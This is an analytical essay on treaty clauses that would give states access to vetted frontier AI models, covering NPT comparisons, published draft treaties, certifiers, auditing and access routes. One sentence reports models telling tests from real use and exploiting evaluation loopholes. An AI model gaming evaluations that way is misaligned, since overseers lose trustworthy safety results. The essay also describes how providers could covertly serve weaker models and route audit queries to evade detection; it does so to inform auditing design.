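# Treaty clauses granting parties access to vetted frontier AI models

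## What an access clause promises and what it asks in return

An access clause is a treaty provision that entitles a state to use artificial intelligence (AI) models built under another state's jurisdiction. In some proposals for an international AI agreement, the state that gains access agrees in return not to develop the most advanced models itself, or not to develop them beyond a set limit.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), listed the United States and China as the main countries whose companies build the most advanced models, and noted that companies in Canada, France and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up. Suppose the Canadian government considers paying for a serious attempt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,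 2026) put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which Canada could afford. Under the treaty, Canada agrees not to make the attempt. In return, the United States agrees to let Canadian ministries, hospitals, universities and firms use American companies' models once those models have passed the safety tests named in the treaty.

There are reasonable arguments for taking such a deal. Anton Leicht argues that a middle power that insists on its own frontier models wastes time and money on a low-margin, winner-takes-all part of the industry. He would rather it sign import deals with several suppliers and keep some less advanced models at home. The research group Forethought adds that AI must be combined with factories, expert know-how and supplier relationships before it creates much value. Most of these are outside the United States, so most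 of the gain should be too. Both arguments depend on the state actually getting the access.

Canadians can already buy access without a treaty, and Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that a formal scheme may be redundant, since the leading chatbots are on sale in most countries. But the seller can withdraw the service. In January 2025, by their count, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including China, Iran and Russia, and Anthropic's list of excluded countries for Claude was longer. Canada is on neither list, but a Canadian government that had ended its own frontier programme would have no alternative if it lost access, so it would still want something firmer than its present good standing with two companies.

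### What the recipient gives up

The restraint a recipient accepts in return for access needs to be measurable. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, an idea taken from an earlier proposal. He points out that such a cap does not stop progress, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models that developers can train under it.

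A treaty might cap training at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times the figure that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) gives for OpenAI's GPT-4. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, two years after signature a Canadian laboratory could train a model under the cap that would have needed 10²⁷ operations on the day of signing, and after four years one that would have needed 10²⁸. A fixed cap therefore keeps Canada behind the leaders but still lets it advance, so a supplier who wants a constant restraint has to keep lowering the cap.

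It also matters who else observes the limit. Under a halt treaty, no party trains models above the limit, so access can only cover models that already exist or fall below it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft of this general kind, would bar work toward AI far beyond human ability and reserve certain supervised AI activities for parties. Under a licensed-development treaty, as in the Canadian example, some parties keep building frontier AI while others refrain. The recipient has most to lose from failed access under this second kind of treaty, because the gap between what it may build and what others are building can keep growing.

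A supplier can also take back its promise faster than a recipient can. The supplier can end access almost at once, while a recipient that wants to resume development first needs a data centre and then has to train a model. Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt frontier facility, and around four months for the fastest frontier build so far. A state that has honoured the restraint for years may also have lost its engineers.

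### Weights, and who can switch a model off

Bengio and colleagues use "frontier AI" to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. Such a model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In training, an algorithm runs through enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The first stage, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

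Inference means running a trained model, which computes an answer from its weights when someone asks a question. Every answer takes computing power, and recent models that work through a problem in steps before answering use more of it. The right to use a model is therefore of little use to a recipient state unless someone has set aside chips to run it for that state's users.

Most organisations that build on a frontier model reach it through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. For example, a Canadian hospital's software could send a patient's notes to the provider's data centre, where the provider runs the model and returns a summary. The model's weights stay with the provider, which can cut off the hospital, or all of Canada, at any time by declining further requests.

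With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the hospital copies the weights to its own machines and runs the model there. The developer never receives the hospital's requests, so it can't refuse them. A website that hosts the weights can take them down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can recall the copies already made. A licence can still limit what the holder may lawfully do with the weights, but it can't physically stop the model from running.

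Making the recipient's supply more secure weakens the supplier's safety controls, because both depend on who holds the weights. A company that runs its own model can repair a fault for every user at once, watch for misuse and refuse dangerous requests. Someone who holds the weights can ignore the repair and, with some further training, remove the refusals. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of arrangements between a fully closed model and a fully open one, including API access that lets customers adapt the model to their own needs. Every drafter of an access clause has to choose an arrangement from that range.

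Safety testing before release complicates the choice between API access and downloadable weights. Under an access clause, a vetted model is one that has passed the tests the agreement names. These tests look for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices that kind of help, and released them with additional safeguards. In those cases, the testers had cleared the model together with its safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can remove those safeguards, so certification of the API version should not extend to a downloadable one.

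A model that passes vetting may still turn out to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A supplier will want the power to change or withdraw a vetted model if a danger is discovered later, and the recipient will want to know what it would get instead.

### A state promises what a company owns

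The arrangement involves three parties, but only the supplier state and the recipient state would sign the treaty. The supplier state is the one where the models are built or hosted. The recipient state accepts the restraint and gains access. The third party is the provider, the company or body that runs the model and serves it to users, which in the Canadian example is a private American firm. It owns the weights, sets the prices, decides when to retire a model and has other customers waiting for the same chips. Dennis and colleagues expect that leading companies may be unwilling to share their most capable systems when exclusive use gives them an advantage.

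A promise from Washington alone would not oblige the company to provide access. The supplier state can pass a law requiring providers to serve recipients on stated terms, or it can buy the service and pass it on. Ho and colleagues describe a version of the second option, in which a proposed international partnership, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would contract with private developers for access. They suggest that membership and access to the Collaborative's safe technology could give states an incentive to join a governance regime, though they call this idea speculative. They also note that systems powerful enough to attract members may be dangerous to spread.

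Canada's promise has the same weakness, though it is easier to overlook. If the Canadian government accepts the restraint, it makes a commitment on behalf of companies and universities it does not own. It would also need a law and some way to detect large training runs. A clause is lopsided if it requires only the recipient to pass domestic legislation.

### Access among other ways of sharing AI's benefits

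Access to models is only one thing a supplier could offer. Dennis and colleagues divide what they call benefit sharing into three categories:

- **Resources** for developing AI: computing power, skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods.
- **Access** to finished systems, through an application, an API or downloadable weights.
- **Financial proceeds**, such as a share of company profits or of the tax on them.

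An access clause falls under the second heading, and the other two have drawbacks that might lead a drafter to choose it. Resources are a poor reward for a promise not to develop, because a state would need them to break that promise. Belfield proposes advanced chips as the reward in a "Secure Chips Agreement", but that agreement requires the importing state to regulate frontier AI to an international standard, not to abstain from developing it. If a state had promised to abstain, a large shipment of chips would call for close inspection of how it used them. Dennis and colleagues also warn that, on some models of AI competition, technology that narrows the gap can lead a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

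Unlike access, money carries little security risk, and recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, so some may prefer it to access of equal cost. But money does little to reassure a government that fears being shut out of frontier AI if nobody will sell it the service.

Access spares the recipient the expense of development and leaves the supplier with a say over use, at least while the supplier keeps the weights. It does less for poor states than for Canada. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection, and Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would do much for societies that also lack infrastructure and trained people. A clause meant for such states may have to borrow from the other two categories. These states could not have built a frontier model anyway, so they give up little today by agreeing to restraint. Suppliers gain most from restraint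 by the few states that could build one.

### The nuclear model

Access clauses are most often compared to the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire them. Article IV preserves every party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. In the AI version, states give up frontier development rather than nuclear weapons, and are promised the use of vetted models rather than peaceful nuclear energy.

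The substitution is inexact because the NPT lets states that give up the bomb build and run their own reactors, while a recipient under an access clause gives up building the very thing it wants to use. The same general-purpose model may also serve both a hospital and a weapons laboratory. Article V of the treaty, which gets less attention, is closer in structure. Under it, states with nuclear weapons would share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for example in excavation, while Articles I and II kept the explosive devices, and control over them, out of the recipients' hands. An API works in roughly the same way, letting users benefit from a model without giving them the model itself.

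### The decisions a drafter has to take

Article IV specifies no quantity, price or delivery date. A state about to close down a frontier programme will want all three in writing. The choices have a rough order, because the early ones limit the later ones.

1. Which models does the supplier owe, who exactly owes them, and by what route do they reach the recipient?
2. How far may the supplied model be behind the most capable one, and do all users in the recipient state get the same version with the same safeguards?
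3. How much computing capacity does the recipient have a right to when there is not enough for everyone?
4. What does it pay, and do poorer states pay less?
5. Which uses does the treaty forbid, including the use of a model's answers to train a rival?
6. Who may see what a recipient's ministries and companies ask the model?
7. On what grounds may the supplier suspend access or end it for good, and after what procedure?
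8. What may the recipient keep in reserve, in models, chips or other suppliers, in case access fails?

The access route chosen under the first question largely determines the supplier's control and the recipient's risks. If the recipient holds the weights, the supplier has little means of enforcing a ban on certain uses, and suspension loses most of its force. Running everything over an API gives the supplier strong powers to restrict use and suspend access, but it also increases the recipient's worries about confidentiality and dependence.

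The next question is whether a state able to build a frontier model would accept these terms as a whole and stop developing its own. Dennis and colleagues think a recipient may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking the shared benefits than by entering a risky race, provided the commitment is credible. That credibility would come from the eight answers.

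## Reading the published drafts for what they promise

The most complete published drafts of an AI treaty do not oblige any state to let another use a model. They specify in detail who may train which models, on how many chips and under whose inspection. A drafter who wants to guarantee access can borrow these limits on training but will have to write the access clause.

Three of these drafts are in the form of articles, and all three are halt treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature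 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The third is by Miotti and Wasil (2023), and Finke cites it among earlier proposals to limit frontier AI.

A promise is most useful to a recipient when it appears in an article, because articles create duties. A preamble states the parties' aims and can help clarify an ambiguous article, but it seldom gives a state anything to claim. The long commentaries that accompany the book's treaty and MIRI's agreement explain the drafters' choices, but they would not be part of a signed treaty.

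### What members may use under the book's treaty and MIRI's agreement

Many articles in these two texts match almost word for word. MIRI's commentary still refers once to an "International Superintelligence Agency", the body that the book's treaty would set up. MIRI's version gives that body's role to a coalition led by the United States and China.

The book's treaty and MIRI's agreement both prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and any further training of an older model that uses more than 10²³. Developers must declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance. Under the book's treaty, a declared run may go ahead after 30 days unless the agency has refused it or asked for more time. Under MIRI's agreement, American and Chinese inspectors must be at the site and approve the run in writing. Canada could still build modest models of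 its own, as Leicht recommends for middle powers, but under MIRI's agreement either the United States or China could block the training.

In return, the preamble to both texts describes the parties as "seeking to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems". Preserving access means letting people keep what they already have. A Canadian hospital that already pays for an American model might hope to keep it, but nobody undertakes to supply a hospital that doesn't have one. MIRI's commentary presents the preamble as following the example of the NPT's, which affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. But Articles IV and V of the NPT turn some of that aim into obligations, and neither AI text has equivalent articles.

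The closest provision to an access clause concerns the budget. Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty lets members make voluntary contributions for several purposes, including capacity-building in other member states and "beneficial uses of safe AI". A rich member could use this provision to help a poorer member's hospitals adopt a model, but it could also contribute nothing and still comply. MIRI's Article III omits this option. It requires members of the Executive Council to fund the budget and doesn't mention beneficial uses.

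Only one sentence in either text deals directly with a party's access to another's model, and it favours the owner. Article XIII lets the treaty body test models trained within the limits, but adds that parties will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. That sentence is there to keep safety testing from becoming a way to obtain a rival's model, and it doesn't forbid ordinary sales. Still, it leaves the owner in control of access, and an access clause would have to remove at least some of that control.

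Outside the articles, MIRI comes closer to offering access. Its discussion of strategy suggests encouraging states to join through benefits such as security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". Infrastructure here most naturally means chips and data centres, and a state that has those still needs a model to run on them. An appendix on reaching the agreement in stages goes further. In the second stage, governments would set up pooled resources so that nations could benefit from AI advances without paying for fully independent programmes. This is very close to the bargain behind an access clause, but MIRI presents the stages as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation and does not specify what would go into the pool. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, which retells the stages for a general reader, leaves out the pool.

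Members would get permission to keep and run AI chips. Each country would move every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities, where inspectors would check that nobody used it for forbidden training. Private owners could keep their chips and go on running models that exist when the treaty is signed, including the versions of ChatGPT at that time.

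The articles reserve such clusters for members. However, the drafters read them as allowing a non-member to rent chips in a member state or use a model over an API. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* commentary mentions banning both as a possible addition. Under the current articles, then, joining would give Canada no better claim to American models than staying out.

Permission to run chips also has conditions. If inspectors can't tell whether a cluster is doing forbidden work, its owner has to switch it off. A state whose ministries depended on that cluster could lose the service only because inspection methods were inadequate. Under MIRI's agreement, but not the book's treaty, the Executive Council may also acquire the means to disable chips remotely and may limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. Both powers affect how much capacity a recipient could count on.

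If American providers stopped serving Canada two years after both countries joined, Canada could raise a concern about how the United States was implementing the treaty. The United States would then have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify. It could reply, correctly, that no article obliges it to supply anything. Even if one did, the responses listed in Article XI were designed to stop dangerous AI development and are poorly suited to restoring a hospital's service. They are extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, and "protective actions" that extend, as a last resort, to military force.

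The Executive Council in MIRI's version starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so the United States could block any decision against itself. A recipient with a grievance would much prefer the book's treaty, whose 15 council members each have one vote and decide most questions by majority.

Leaving the treaty would make Canada's position worse. Both drafts require a withdrawing party to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either hand its large clusters over to approved control or make them permanently inoperable. A state that left because others had cut off its access would lose the chips it might have used to run a substitute.

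### Access when nobody may train a larger model

A halt treaty makes an access clause easier to write, because the list of powerful models mostly stops growing. MIRI estimates that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and its *Summary* gives about 30 above 10²⁵. Drafters could name the models that parties would get access to, much as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty named the ships that each navy had to scrap. If the halt held, Canada's capability lag would stay at whatever level the list initially set.

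Whether the promise holds depends on more than the training cap, because developers can achieve more under the cap as training methods improve. Those improvements can come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, by itself cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about seven. Both texts therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as large training runs.

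Both texts restrict research into the methods used to create frontier models, but their definitions of those methods exclude techniques that leave a trained model's weights unchanged, such as giving the model better instructions (prompting). MIRI's commentary acknowledges that a new prompting method could make an old model do much better on an important test. A provider could therefore keep improving the service it sells at home without training anything. A clause that named only the model would not entitle Canada to those improvements.

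Repairs would be harder to arrange. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, so the 10²³ limit applies to it. A provider that found a dangerous fault in a supplied model could retrain it only within that limit, unless the treaty body granted an exception. Both texts allow exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A provider might therefore get permission to train a better medical model above the limit during a halt, but neither text has a rule on which members could use it.

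Miotti and Wasil's treaty would end the use of existing models above its threshold, whereas the discussion so far assumes that a halt leaves them in use. The threshold also starts at 10²⁴ operations, but it covers deployment, transfer, possession and use as well as development. GPT-4 is far above it, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that MIRI puts at about 5 × 10²⁴, is also above it. Canada would have to stop a hospital from running gpt-oss-120B on its own small cluster, which MIRI's agreement would allow. An access clause added to Miotti and Wasil's text could cover only systems below the threshold, and users of any system above 10²¹ operations would have to show that they were following the required safeguards.

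Yet theirs is the only one of the three texts with an article devoted to sharing benefits. Under Article VII, each party undertakes to collaborate in good faith on measures to distribute the potential benefits of safe AI globally. Unlike a preamble, this binds governments, but only to work on the matter together. It would be hard to fault a supplier that attended every meeting and rejected each proposal on plausible grounds.

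The same treaty is the only one whose articles mention an API. Article IV requires each party to prepare and test emergency plans, and gives withdrawing API access as an example of how to stop a dangerous model from spreading. The treaty provides no notice period, appeal or replacement for users who lose the service.

A halt may also end in stages. Finke envisages gradual increases in the training limit. He recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safe development. Each increase would let the countries with the most chips build better models than those on Canada's list, so the list would need a rule for adding models.

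MIRI mentions the creation of a globally monitored AI development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions in its agreement. If only that project could train frontier models, the halt would become licensed development. The agreement contains no rule on who could then use what the project built.

### Access when some states keep building

Under a licensed-development treaty, a fixed list of models would soon be out of date. In 2024, Belfield thought that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, might be possible by 2030. If Canada had agreed to stop at 10²⁶, an American run of that size would use 2,000 times as much computation as the largest Canadian one. Computation is only a rough guide to ability, but a promise of the models available at signature would lose value every year, and Canada would give up more by keeping to its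 limit.

Belfield's proposals belong to this second type, though they are plans for institutions and contain no draft articles. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI's benefits. It would encourage frontier development under supervision. The benefits it shared could include training people, building computing infrastructure and running joint projects that use AI for public goods. The agency's findings would also determine which states could import advanced chips under the Secure Chips Agreement.

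Chips are a route to models here, because a country needs them both to train powerful systems and to run them on a large scale. Belfield points out that participating states could deny a country the most powerful AI systems by withholding the chips. But the right to buy chips doesn't include access to any company's model. Canada could be certified, fill a data centre with the latest hardware, and still depend on an American firm's willingness to sell it a model to run there.

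This plan is clearer on suspension than any of the treaty texts. A state that falls out of compliance may no longer import advanced chips, and the participating states can reassess once it corrects its regulation. The penalty would hurt quickly, because new generations make old chips obsolete within months or years, so a state can't avoid it by stockpiling. Belfield does not set out how a state could contest a finding of noncompliance.

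Belfield also outlines an access tier. He suggests that participating states could export chips with deliberately slow connections to one another to countries that would not qualify for ordinary chips. Owners would struggle to combine these chips into a cluster for frontier training. MIRI's commentary explains that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so a cluster with slow connections can run models but effectively cannot train them. A recipient could then run a supplied model on its own territory, and its neighbours would worry less that it might use the same machines to break its promise.

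Belfield also proposes a US-led partnership in which allied governments and companies would carry out frontier training together. One precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, whose three tiers of partners reflect how much each paid, how much technology it receives and how early it gets access. This is a workable way to rank investors, but it fits an access clause badly because a recipient under such a clause contributes restraint, which a ranking by financial contribution would not credit.

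Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed a body modelled on the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping. According to Belfield, it would certify whole jurisdictions, whereas Belfield's proposed agency would monitor individual firms and facilities.

Whether certification applies to jurisdictions or to individual facilities affects who loses access after a breach. If one Canadian laboratory secretly carried out a forbidden training run, a body that certifies jurisdictions would judge Canada as a whole. Hospitals there could then lose their service if access depended on the certificate. Monitoring by facility makes a narrower penalty possible, but Belfield's chip agreement gives up some of that advantage because decisions on imports are made state by state.

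### Newer calls for access

Some recent proposals give access a more central role. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, argues that no binding regime on extreme risks will win broad support unless the same agreement also provides access. It proposes commitments to pool computing power within regions, treat open foundation models as public goods and help countries adapt open models. It cites Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, as an example.

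This promise differs from one that lets parties use vetted frontier models. A ministry that has downloaded an open model cannot have its access suspended, but these commitments give Canada no claim on whatever the leading American companies are selling at the time. They also restrain states less. States would take on obligations about extreme risks but keep full discretion over matters such as data policy and industrial strategy, so Canada would not obviously have to end a frontier programme.

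*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) would promote controlled cross-border flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications. Of those four, only applications would count as access under an access clause. The paper cites as precedent the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's TRIPS Agreement on intellectual property. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Okolo, Reis and colleagues, combines technology transfer and the redistribution of economic gains with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, which at least puts the benefits and the restrictions in the same scheme.

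Both frameworks focus mainly on countries that current AI development is leaving behind. That is a good reason to share benefits, but an access clause is meant to offer access in exchange for giving up a frontier programme, and most of these countries do not have one. A drafter who starts from either framework will have to add a reason for a country like Canada to sign.

### The terms side by side

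The table compares the three treaty texts with Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which is a plan without articles. "None" means no provision on the point.

| | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty | MIRI's agreement | Miotti and Wasil's treaty | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Halt | Halt | Halt | Licensed development |
| Restraint | No training above 10²⁴ operations | The same; US and Chinese inspectors must approve runs above 10²² | No development, possession or use of systems above 10²⁴ | Regulate frontier AI to the agency's standard |
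| Use of existing frontier models | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| What the articles promise | Voluntary funding, partly for beneficial uses | No access to models | Good-faith collaboration on distributing benefits | No articles; the plan offers chip imports |
| To whom | Members | None | The world at large | States the agency finds compliant |
| Offered only in a preamble or commentary | Preserving access to AI's benefits | The same, plus infrastructure and pooled resources | Acknowledgement of possible future benefits | Not applicable |
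| Access tier | None | None | None | Chips with slow connections for some states |
| Capability lag | None | None | None | None |
| Price | None | None | None | States buy the chips; no price set |
| Suspension | Owners switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify | The same, possibly by remote control | API withdrawal as an emergency measure | Imports stop if a state does not comply |
| Remedy for lost access | None | None | None specific; parties negotiate disputes | Reassessment once the state complies again |

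## Stating which models are owed, by whom and by what route

None of the published drafts obliges a state to supply a model, so none specifies which model a state would have to supply. A drafter could list the models by name, promise "the latest vetted model", or promise any model that reaches a minimum score on agreed tests. All three wordings leave the supplier some room to deliver less than the recipient expected.

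A named list is easy to check. If the annex gives Canada three models from two American companies and one is missing, Canada can cite the entry. A named list suits a treaty that halts development, but under one that licenses further development, better models would overtake the listed ones within months. Providers also retire old models, so Canada could end up with a right to models that no one runs any more. The parties can agree to revise the annex every six months, but if each revision needs American consent, the United States can keep the list out of date by refusing.

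A clause covering "the latest vetted model" needs no revision when new models appear, but it doesn't entitle Canada to a new model until someone has vetted it. Where vetting is voluntary, as it is in the United States, a company can keep its best model to itself by not submitting it. Models may also be vetted before release. By May 2026 the US government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The clause therefore has to specify whether Canada is owed such a model once it passes or only once it goes on sale. "Latest" is also ambiguous, because a company might release a small, cheap model a week after its flagship, and the small model would then count as the latest.

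A drafter can close most of these gaps by requiring a provider to submit a model for testing within a fixed number of days after it first sells the model or uses it in its own business. The rule has to cover internal use because a company may gain most from a strong model that it never sells.

A treaty could guarantee performance by setting a minimum test score and let the supplier choose which model to provide. A fixed score soon becomes too easy, and the supplier can then meet it with its weakest model. A better requirement would be, say, 95% of the score of the best model on general sale in the supplier state. Developers can also train a model on the test questions, which raises its score without making it more useful to a hospital. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a platform that grades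 models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But if the treaty relied on that platform, an agency of the supplier state would both hold the questions and mark the answers.

The best wording probably adds a parity rule that gives Canadian users the same version of the same model that the provider serves to its paying business customers at home. The relative score then sets the minimum, and the list records which models currently qualify. A company that wanted to give Canadians worse access would have to run a separate, inferior service for them, and its own engineers would know about it.

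### A weaker model under the same name

Running a separate, worse service is not difficult. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a provider could bill customers for one model and serve another. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, or a quantised copy, whose weights have been rounded to fewer digits so that it needs less memory and costs less to run. A provider may do this without bad intent, for example by sending some requests to a less loaded version when a model is busy. Under an access clause, the provider would be tempted to choose Canada's requests for the substitute.

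Canada would have trouble proving the switch. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that told different models apart by their writing about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of one series about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues tried the method on four models and their quantised copies, accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing. A statistical comparison of outputs caught the switch in fewer than a fifth of trials on the smaller models. When asked, the models correctly reported their size or level of quantisation less than 5% of the time.

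A provider that expects an audit can mix genuine and substitute answers, or recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. A minimum-score clause is very vulnerable to the second method, because the official test would always reach the real model. Canada's testers would need new questions that look like ordinary hospital queries.

The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word are better evidence, and some APIs return them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned the top 20 and Anthropic returned none. Several providers had also restricted related features after researchers used those features to reconstruct a model's full set of probabilities. Providers may therefore refuse to give this data to every customer, but a treaty could require them to give it to named auditors.

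Newer tests may narrow the gap. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduces a test for detecting quantised, further-trained or wholly replaced models, and applies it to three major public APIs. Such tests normally need a sample of the genuine model's behaviour. An auditor can collect one by running a copy of an open-weight model, but only the provider can run a closed one. The clause should therefore have the certifying body record a large set of outputs when it vets the model and keep the questions secret.

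### Who certifies a model as vetted

The simplest certifier is the supplier's own agency. In the United States this would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers often give it versions of their models that few other bodies receive, with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can see what the models would do without them.

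Canada would still be relying on a body it has no influence over. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader and no longer published its research, and that its staff reported to the White House. The government's separate tests of hacking ability are voluntary too. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that a White House official announced in August that the tests were final but did not immediately give the metrics. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. If the treaty defined "vetted" by those tests, Canada would be accepting a standard it could not read.

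The vetting agency also has a conflict of interest. It might pass a model too easily to help its country's companies sell abroad, or delay an application to keep a strong model at home. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the hacking tests, the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and judges which models cross it. It proposes federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres would be independent of the developers, but they would not be independent of the US government, which matters more for Canada.

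A network of national institutes would spread the control. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Canada and the United States but not China. In July 2025 it published its third joint testing exercise, on AI agents, and the EU's AI Office ran part of the cybersecurity work (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). In 2026 the members completed their first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators, which the British institute, AISI, summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This work makes results from different countries easier to compare, but the network does not pass or fail models. The treaty would have to give it that job, and the members would have to be willing to do it.

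The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body legal power over models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate general-purpose models itself, and require developers to change a model or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses the Office access risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

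But these are powers to investigate, and no model needs European approval before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's documents do not settle the matter, or to investigate systemic risks. According to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to begin with technical talks. The office is also short of staff. Christoph calls the responsible unit small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators even smaller, and cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

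A treaty body would face the same shortage, and it would have to build laboratories from nothing and guard versions of models with their safeguards off. It makes more sense as a reviewer. The supplier's agency, which already sees models early, would test first and hand over its results, and the treaty body could repeat any test it doubted. If the agency had not decided within, say, 60 days, the treaty body would take over the case. The model should not pass automatically, because a dangerous one could then be approved through a missed deadline.

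### Whether the recipient may test the model itself

Canada would want to test whether this is the model it was promised, and whether the model is safe and useful in Canadian conditions, such as with medical notes in French. Unannounced questions and the model's word probabilities can do much to confirm which model it is, but testing its safety and usefulness may need deeper access.

A treaty could borrow wording from the EU's rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, lets the European Commission request access to a model through an API, to its source code and weights, and to the machines that host it, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds. It can also make the provider turn off any logging of what the testers do, which would stop the company from collecting their questions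 and preparing for them next time. The provider could still use a filter that recognises test questions as they arrive, so the testers would still have to disguise them.

The EU gets this access because companies want to sell in its market. A company might decide that Canada's market is not worth the trouble, so Canada needs a right to access in the treaty. Suppliers will resist giving every recipient a version without safeguards. Canada's existing safety institute could instead send testers to examine that version on the provider's premises and take away only their results.

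The clause must also specify what happens if the model fails. The supplier should have to repair it or provide another that meets the definition. Otherwise, a recipient might lose its service because it tested the model carefully and reported what it found.

### Four access routes

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave its name to the practice of letting people use a model while withholding what they would need to copy it. Shevlane treats a model as both information, because it is a file that people can copy and pass on, and a tool, because it can do tasks such as finishing an essay. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. This requires controls on who may ask the model for what, and controls that stop users from modifying the model or building their own copy.

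Releasing only part of the information doesn't work nearly as well. Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that makes it produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either couldn't use it or found substitute code online and had a working chatbot.

Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API. At the time, OpenAI discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots with it, but the company launched ChatGPT before the end of 2022. Providers can change the rules of structured access, which is a good reason for a recipient to want its conditions of access in a treaty.

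Critics could object that the arrangement concentrates power in the developers. Shevlane answers that governments can regulate who gets what, and that handing out copies wouldn't really share power either, because each user could do as they liked but would gain no say over the common rules. An ordinary API contract gives Canada neither a copy of the model nor a say over those rules. The treaty can give it a say even if it doesn't provide a copy.

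In 2022 structured access mostly meant an API. Shevlane thought controlling software on users' own machines would be "an uphill struggle". Some ordinary processors already had sealed areas, designed so that even the machine's owner could not look inside. Specialised chips that run large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, have since gained them too, and a treaty drafter now has four routes to choose from.

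With a shared API, a hospital in Toronto sends the provider an encrypted request. The provider decrypts it, checks the account and its usage limits, and runs the model on chips that serve many customers at once. Users could try to train an imitation of the model on its answers, but limits on the number of requests slow this down.

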